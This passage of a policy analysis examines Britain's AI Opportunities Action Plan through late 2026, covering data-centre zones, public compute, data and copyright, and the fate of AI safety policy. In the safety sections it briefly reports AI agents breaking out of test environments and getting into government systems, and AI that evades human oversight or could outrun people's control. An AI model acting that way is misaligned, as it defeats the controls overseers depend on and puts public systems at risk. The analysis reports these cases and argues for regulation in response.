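The planning data do not yet show that designation speeds anything up. Data Centre Review published figures that Search Acumen, a property data firm, obtained under freedom of information law. South Oxfordshire, where Culham lies, granted one relevant permission in 2025, down from five in 2024 and eight in 2023. North Tyneside granted ten, up from four, but many of those projects were under way before the zone existed. One year of small numbers is too little to judge by, and developers may be waiting until they are sure of a grid connection before they apply.

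In October 2026, HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* estimated that Britain would need 6 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity by 2030. Each AI Growth Zone has to show that it can support at least 500 megawatts. Five zones of that size would provide 2.5 gigawatts, less than half of that estimate, and most of them have barely started, which leaves little time before 2030.

### Energy, water and who was consulted

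Data centres use a lot of electricity, and many use a lot of water for cooling. Opponents fear higher emissions and pressure on local supplies. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (27 October 2026) argues that these opponents had almost no access to the ministers making the policy. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on data centres were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met two community groups, both after deciding to designate their areas, and neither ministers nor the most senior officials met any environmental groups.

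Spotlight on Corruption also found that the government had held no national public consultation on the zones and published no national assessment of their environmental and social effects. Its Sustainability Working Group had met once. Germany, Canada and Ireland consulted the public on their data-centre strategies. Spotlight wants a halt to new data centres until Britain has strict rules for them.

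The 84% is not very surprising, because ministers wanted companies to pay for the data centres and so had to talk to them. The complete absence of environmental groups is much harder to defend, because a few meetings would have taken ministers little time or effort.

A government spokesperson replied that data centres should "deliver benefits for the communities that host them", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Says Senior UK Officials Met 137 Businesses, No Environmental Groups* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. The government also said it welcomed environmental groups' views. It did not dispute the number of meetings, according to the same summary.

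The Treasury published its Data Centre Covenant the next day. It says developers of "strategic" data centres must pay for the energy costs they create, agree a local investment plan with the community, and report their energy and water use every year. New centres should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or better, meaning cooling and other overheads add no more than 30% to the electricity the computers use. They should also limit their demand on public water supplies, for example by recirculating cooling water.

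These standards are sensible and answer several of Spotlight's complaints. But they bind only developers who want the extra government help that comes with strategic status. HM Treasury encourages other developers to meet them. The government still has not agreed to a national consultation on data centres' environmental impact. It had rejected calls for one by 28 November, as Orwell (2026) reported for the local radio site BOB fm in *UK Government Rejects National Consultation on Environmental Impact of AI Data Centres*.

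### What twentyfold buys

By Clifford's figures, a twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource (AIRR) would be good value for money, but it would still fall far behind a need for compute that grows fourfold every year.

Growing twentyfold in five years means growing by about 82% a year. If researchers' need for computing power grows fourfold a year, it increases twentyfold in a little over two years. If the AIRR had exactly met that need at the start, the enlarged version would meet about 2% of it after five years. Keeping pace would take around 128 times the original spending on chips, even at the lower price.

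The target still has some value. Fourfold growth reasonably describes what frontier companies have needed to train their largest models, but most university researchers do not train models of that kind. In the plan, the UK government said a twentyfold expansion would let the AIRR train several AI models a year and keep its research capability up to date. The expansion is probably enough to train several models a year if they are of modest size. It cannot give Britain a public rival to the frontier companies, and ministers should not suggest that it can.

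Demand from start-ups already looks much larger than supply. In June 2026, UK Sovereign AI, the government's investment unit, reported over 200 applications in three months for more than 67 million hours of chip time. That is enough to run about 7,600 chips continuously for a year, nearly as many as OpenAI had planned for the first phase of Stargate UK. In response, the unit doubled the AIRR compute available to start-ups it supports (Sovereign AI, *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups*, 2026). The figure overstates what applicants would pay for, because they ask for more when compute is free, but it still suggests that the machines will be used.

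Progress towards the target is uneven:

| Project | Public money | State of the project |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Not stated in the progress report | Running since July 2025 |
| Cambridge supercomputer | £36 million | Sixfold increase promised for spring 2026 |
| Cloud capacity for the AIRR | Up to £250 million | Earmarked by January 2026 |
| Next national supercomputer, Edinburgh | £750 million | Funded by January 2026 |

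The table comes from the UK government progress report, except for the Cambridge cost, which comes from a summary by the law firm CMS, *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan 2026 progress report*.

The plan deserves little credit for Isambard-AI, the obvious success. When the UK government responded to the plan in January 2025, it already counted the machine as part of the existing AIRR and expected researchers to start using it within months. A year later, the government presented the launch as progress on the twentyfold expansion. The Edinburgh supercomputer does not fit neatly within the plan either. Clifford explicitly excluded non-AI supercomputing from his review, and the Edinburgh machine is the next general-purpose national supercomputer. It succeeds one that the government had extended only until November 2026.

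The budget is also unclear. In his foreword to the progress report, Starmer wrote of £2 billion to expand compute twentyfold. But the law firm Pinsent Masons said the 2025 spending review provided over £2 billion for the whole plan, including the AIRR expansion. If Pinsent Masons is right, there is less money for compute than Starmer implied.

UK Sovereign AI is at least operating. It has up to £500 million and had made three equity investments by June 2026, according to Reeves in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*. That month Starmer also announced a sovereign compute strategy for British start-ups, alongside £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £60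 million for the unit's fund for investing in British AI companies. This 12% increase will help a few young companies, but it is very small for a unit that Clifford wanted to help create national champions at the frontier.

### Public data and the copyright dispute

The National Data Library received over £100 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had published guidelines for making government data ready for AI and opened its first call for ideas from researchers and companies, two steps Clifford had asked for.

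The five or more valuable datasets that he wanted made available quickly are harder to find. The UK government's progress report named two projects under public data it had begun to unlock. One is the Health Data Research Service, to which the government and the Wellcome charity have committed up to £600 million. It should eventually give researchers one secure place to apply for regional and national health data, instead of many. It appointed its chief executive in the same month as the progress report, so it was still being set up. The other is the AI Education Content Store, a collection of curriculum and assessment material meant to make AI tools more accurate for teachers. The report's link to it leads to a login page.

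Neither is a public dataset that any AI developer can download. Health records should not be open to everyone, since patients would object, but the lack of public datasets meant that a year's work had produced little that a start-up could use. UK Sovereign AI had also begun paying for new data, including a collection of molecular structures from the OpenBind consortium for drug discovery.

The government did more on cultural material than its partial agreement to Clifford's proposed British media dataset had suggested. By January 2026 it was piloting the Creative Content Exchange with 12 institutions, including the National Archives and the Natural History Museum. The exchange is a marketplace where institutions can license digitised works, so it depends on copyright owners being able to charge for their use.

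The argument over text and data mining matters to the action plan. Under EU law, AI developers may generally copy works that they can lawfully access unless the owners reserve their rights. The government's consultation favoured a similar exception with an opt-out. Writers, musicians and publishers objected that they would bear the burden of protecting their work.

The objectors seem to have won. In March 2026, the government reported that most respondents had "rejected the originally preferred proposal", according to Claw Times, citing CNBC. The word "originally" implies that ministers no longer preferred it. Rights holders who had feared in January 2025 that the government would ignore their replies were apparently too pessimistic. But the law remained unsettled, and the next month OpenAI gave copyright as one of its reasons for pausing Stargate UK. If OpenAI's explanation is true, the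 uncertainty was still deterring the companies Clifford wanted to attract more than a year after he wrote that it needed to be "urgently resolved".

### The claim that 38 of 50 actions were met

In January 2026, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, wrote that the government had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. In the introduction to the same report, the government claims more carefully to have "met our commitments against 38 of the 50 actions". The difference matters because Clifford made the recommendations, but ministers wrote the commitments, and many of those were only to explore something or publish a document.

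For Recommendation 1, for example, Clifford wanted an investment commitment for compute, but ministers promised a roadmap instead. They have published one, so they can fairly say that they kept their word. Similarly, the government promised to establish AI Growth Zones, and it can count five designations as a success before anyone has built a new data centre in them. The twentyfold expansion of the AIRR is not due until 2030.

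The count also gives every action the same weight, so publishing guidelines for datasets counts as much as building the infrastructure the rest of the plan depends on. The total of 38 is therefore a reasonable measure of how busy the government had been, but a poor measure of how much of the plan had been delivered.

The score is the government's own, from its public dashboard, and no auditor or parliamentary committee appears to have checked it. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a minister told a committee which indicators the department would track, including the share of civil servants in digital roles and the use of AI across government. Those would measure results better than a count of completed actions, but the letter does not assess the 38 actions in the government's count. So far, a property data firm and a few campaign groups have done the outside checking, mostly through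 freedom of information requests.

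## Did safety lose its place?

The plan's critics were right about one of the three things that can be checked: the government promised a law on frontier AI in January 2025 and has still not introduced one. It kept funding AISI, and gave it a large increase in October 2026. Ministers said little about danger at the plan's launch but a great deal by late 2026.

### What the plan and the speech say

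Only two of the plan's 50 recommendations, numbers 23 and 29, are mainly meant to find or reduce the harm that AI systems might do. A more generous count would reach five by adding number 5, on the security and environmental risks of data centres; number 25, on money for regulators to build up their knowledge of AI; and number 26, on guidance that regulators should enable "safe AI innovation".

In recommendation 23, Clifford asked the government to keep supporting AISI and expand its research. In the UK government text, he also said that the top priority of any future regulation of frontier models should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that AISI had built up. AISI relied on companies choosing to let it test their models before release, and a law that turned it into an enforcer might have made them less willing. This was a reasonable worry, but the plan's main recommendation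 on safety was therefore also an argument for caution about safety law.

Recommendation 29 is about assurance, which means checking that an AI system works as its maker claims. Clifford wanted the government to build assurance tools itself and to expand a programme of AISI research grants. His stated purpose was "to increase trust and adoption", so here too he valued safety partly because it could help growth.

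The two recommendations belong to a group of eight on regulation, safety and assurance. Three of the others, numbers 26 to 28, would have regulators encourage AI. Number 28 goes furthest because its central body could override sector rules. Clifford wanted this body to have a "higher risk tolerance" than existing regulators, though he suggested starting with small trials of specific products.

In his speech, Starmer argued that the state should do more about AI's benefits: "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". The line may seem to downgrade safety, but he didn't call for the state to do less about it. He had just praised the previous government for founding AISI and said that Britain would lead an international AI safety test later that month. Still, he gave safety only a few sentences in a long speech.

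Starmer's promise on regulation was more important. He said Britain would "test and understand AI before we regulate it", so that the rules would be proportionate and based on science. AISI had already been testing models for over a year, so this did not rule out an early law. But he did not say how much understanding would be enough, so the government could always delay a law by saying it needed to learn more.

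There is a good defence of the plan's omission of risk. Ministers had asked Clifford to find opportunities, and were addressing the dangers separately through AISI and a promised law. Counting the plan's safety recommendations therefore proves little on its own. But the defence works only if the government carried on with both.

### AISI's new name and new home

A month after the plan came out, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks or commit fraud. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

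This change narrowed the institute's work. When Sunak's government launched it in 2023, it described work ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the possibility of humans losing control of AI. Starmer's government dropped the work on social harms and kept the work on loss of control. Anyone who thinks discrimination by AI systems is a safety problem can fairly call the change a retreat, though those mainly worried about extreme risks lost much less.

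AISI's work since then supports this reading, because it suggests that the institute has not given up on safety in the older sense. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. It said that companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the passages that Burnham read to MPs the next day. In them, AISI said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, but it believed that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability "to oversee and control them".

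In July 2026 the prime minister, Burnham, moved AISI into his own office, alongside the AI Taskforce. Only one sentence of the government's announcement was about AISI. The Taskforce's remit was to transform public services and "unlock growth and prosperity". The announcement quoted Burnham, Vallance and Narayan, and their only reference to AI's dangers was Narayan's promise to "secure our country".

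The move seems to have worked as a safety measure, though it did not begin as one. Burnham said his warning to MPs came partly from AISI and partly from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. He also gave Sunak credit for founding the institute, which he called a "global asset". Starmer's launch publicity had presented the plan as a break with Sunak's approach, so this was quite a change of tone from a Labour prime minister.

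AISI's new position in the prime minister's office is insecure, though, because a prime minister can also move it out, shrink it or change its remit. In its response to the plan, the government had said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, one that Parliament sets up by law. That would have protected it better from a prime minister who did not want to hear its warnings.

### Where the money went

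The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave AISI £240 million. Sunak's government had started the work in 2023 with £100 million. The sums cover different periods, so they do not show how much the yearly budget rose, but they do not suggest that Labour was shrinking AISI. By December 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, put its technical staff at over a hundred.

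The clearest increase came in October 2026, when the chancellor, John Healey, announced AI spending for his first Budget. HM Treasury listed another £120 million for AISI, half as much again as it got in the Spending Review, along with £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber-defence projects. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) put the itemised allocations at £621 million, two-thirds of it for security. The totals depend on what is included. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, reported more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms together, and the Prime Minister's Office counted £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

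| Spending | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | £240 million | June 2025 |
| The plan as a whole | £2 billion | June 2025 |
| AI chips and hardware | £1.1 billion | June 2026 |
| AISI, additional | £120 million | October 2026 |
| Biosecurity | £165 million | October 2026 |
| Cyber defence, two projects | £130 million | October 2026 |
| Fund for British AI companies, additional | £60 million | October 2026 |

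Mind the Product's *UK Government earmarks £2 billion for AI Action Plan* puts the plan's funding at £2 billion. AISI's £240 million is about 12% of that. The government set aside £400 million of the £2 billion just for new chips for the public AI supercomputer, which is more than the £360 million AISI has received in its two rounds combined.

Supercomputers are expensive, while AISI mostly needs skilled people and access to companies' models, so the gap in spending does not show that ministers neglected safety. Changes in funding over time are a better guide to their priorities, and in October 2026 AISI's increase was twice that of the fund for British AI companies.

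A stronger objection is that most of the new security money does not make AI safer. Of the £165 million for biosecurity, £100 million is for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI against all kinds of biological threats, including natural outbreaks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the lab will first work on detecting threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The remaining £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Preparing for misuse in this way could be very valuable if AI makes biological weapons easier to build, but it does little to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

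The cyber projects also promote AI adoption, which Clifford wanted anyway. A £60 million National Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend British systems, and £25 million of that is a challenge fund for British firms. A £70 million centre will use AI tools to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Only the £120 million for AISI, about a fifth of the itemised package, clearly pays for examining AI systems themselves.

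The biosecurity lab will also depend on companies that AISI tests. OpenAI is providing £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Credits cost a company less than their face value, so the combined total of up to £200 million is not equivalent to that much cash. It helps that the lab will be an independent non-profit organisation, separate from AISI, but a government that relies on two companies for its defences against disease may still find it harder to impose rules that they dislike.

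Even so, funding for safety increased, which does not support the claim of a retreat. The Treasury justified the package by saying that Britain would get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses could withstand the threats. The case for more safety funding therefore still treated safety as a condition for growth.

### The promised law on frontier AI

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, according to the IAPP, a professional body for people who work on privacy and AI governance. The wording was weaker by that July, when the monarch read out the new government's plans for legislation in its first King's Speech. Bond, in *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, quotes a commitment only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation".

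The UK government's response to Clifford's plan was more specific. The government agreed to recommendation 23 and said DSIT would consult on proposed legislation for the next generation of the most powerful models. The law would protect citizens from "critical risks" and give companies enough certainty to "help kickstart growth". The government gave spring 2025 as the delivery date.

The government held no consultation in spring 2025, and it did not mention the bill in its progress report of January 2026. None of the 37 bills the King announced in May 2026 was an AI bill. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found the omission conspicuous, given the government's stated ambitions.

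The same speech did include a Regulating for Growth Bill. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* explains that the bill would give a legal basis to regulatory "sandboxes", in which businesses can test new products, including AI, while the government temporarily relaxes existing rules. These are close to the trial licences Clifford had suggested in recommendation 28. A sandbox can be safe, because the tests take place under controlled conditions and regulators can learn from them. But ministers had promised the frontier law in writing, and their response had not mentioned Clifford's licensing idea. Sixteen months later they were legislating for something like his licences and had left out the frontier law. This is the best evidence that ministers had made safety a lower priority for the sake of growth.

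Ministers began to sound more open to new rules that autumn. In Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), a government spokesperson said nobody should assume that the existing framework would "always be sufficient". In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He could point to a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, but laws on such narrower harms do not govern how a company develops or tests a frontier model.

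The nearest thing to a frontier AI measure was an idea for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers would explore using the bill and its wider regime to protect essential services from AI that evades human oversight. They would also look at how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. This could be useful, but the bill mainly covers organisations that might suffer an attack, such as hospitals and water companies, and their IT suppliers. The only amendment Burnham's office announced on 30 November would commit ministers to review whether the bill's rules should cover government services.

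That October, Narayan also told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but he had no legal power to make them comply.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's work but points out that it is not a regulator. Companies do not have to show it a new model before release, tell it about incidents or act when its assessment differs from their own. The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's framework, including the lack of any power to stop a deployment and weak protection for whistleblowers. Its recommendations include a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

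The committee made its case in Clifford's own terms, arguing that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust, and that AI agents had damaged that trust by breaking out of test environments and getting into government systems. If so, leaving out the frontier law was a mistake even for a government that cared only about growth.

Burnham sought international rules first. On 30 November he called for countries to agree on four guardrails: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. He wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He had raised the idea of global standards at the United Nations in September, but hours earlier President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligent AI, according to Hits Radio's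 *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

There is a serious argument for going abroad first, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models and British law has limited reach over what they do at home. Cooperation with AISI has also given Britain influence that it could lose if a company became hostile. But a voluntary system works only while companies are willing to cooperate. When Burnham described his guardrails to MPs, Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

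Britain could also pursue a treaty and a law at the same time. It could require companies that offer frontier models to British customers to report serious incidents and give AISI access before release, while it negotiates the rest. Ministers had not committed to such a law by 1 December, when Khan (2026) objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* that "principles are not laws". Starmer's reason for waiting was that Britain should test and understand AI first. That reason has become much weaker, because AISI has now been testing frontier models for three years and has told the prime minister that it is worried.
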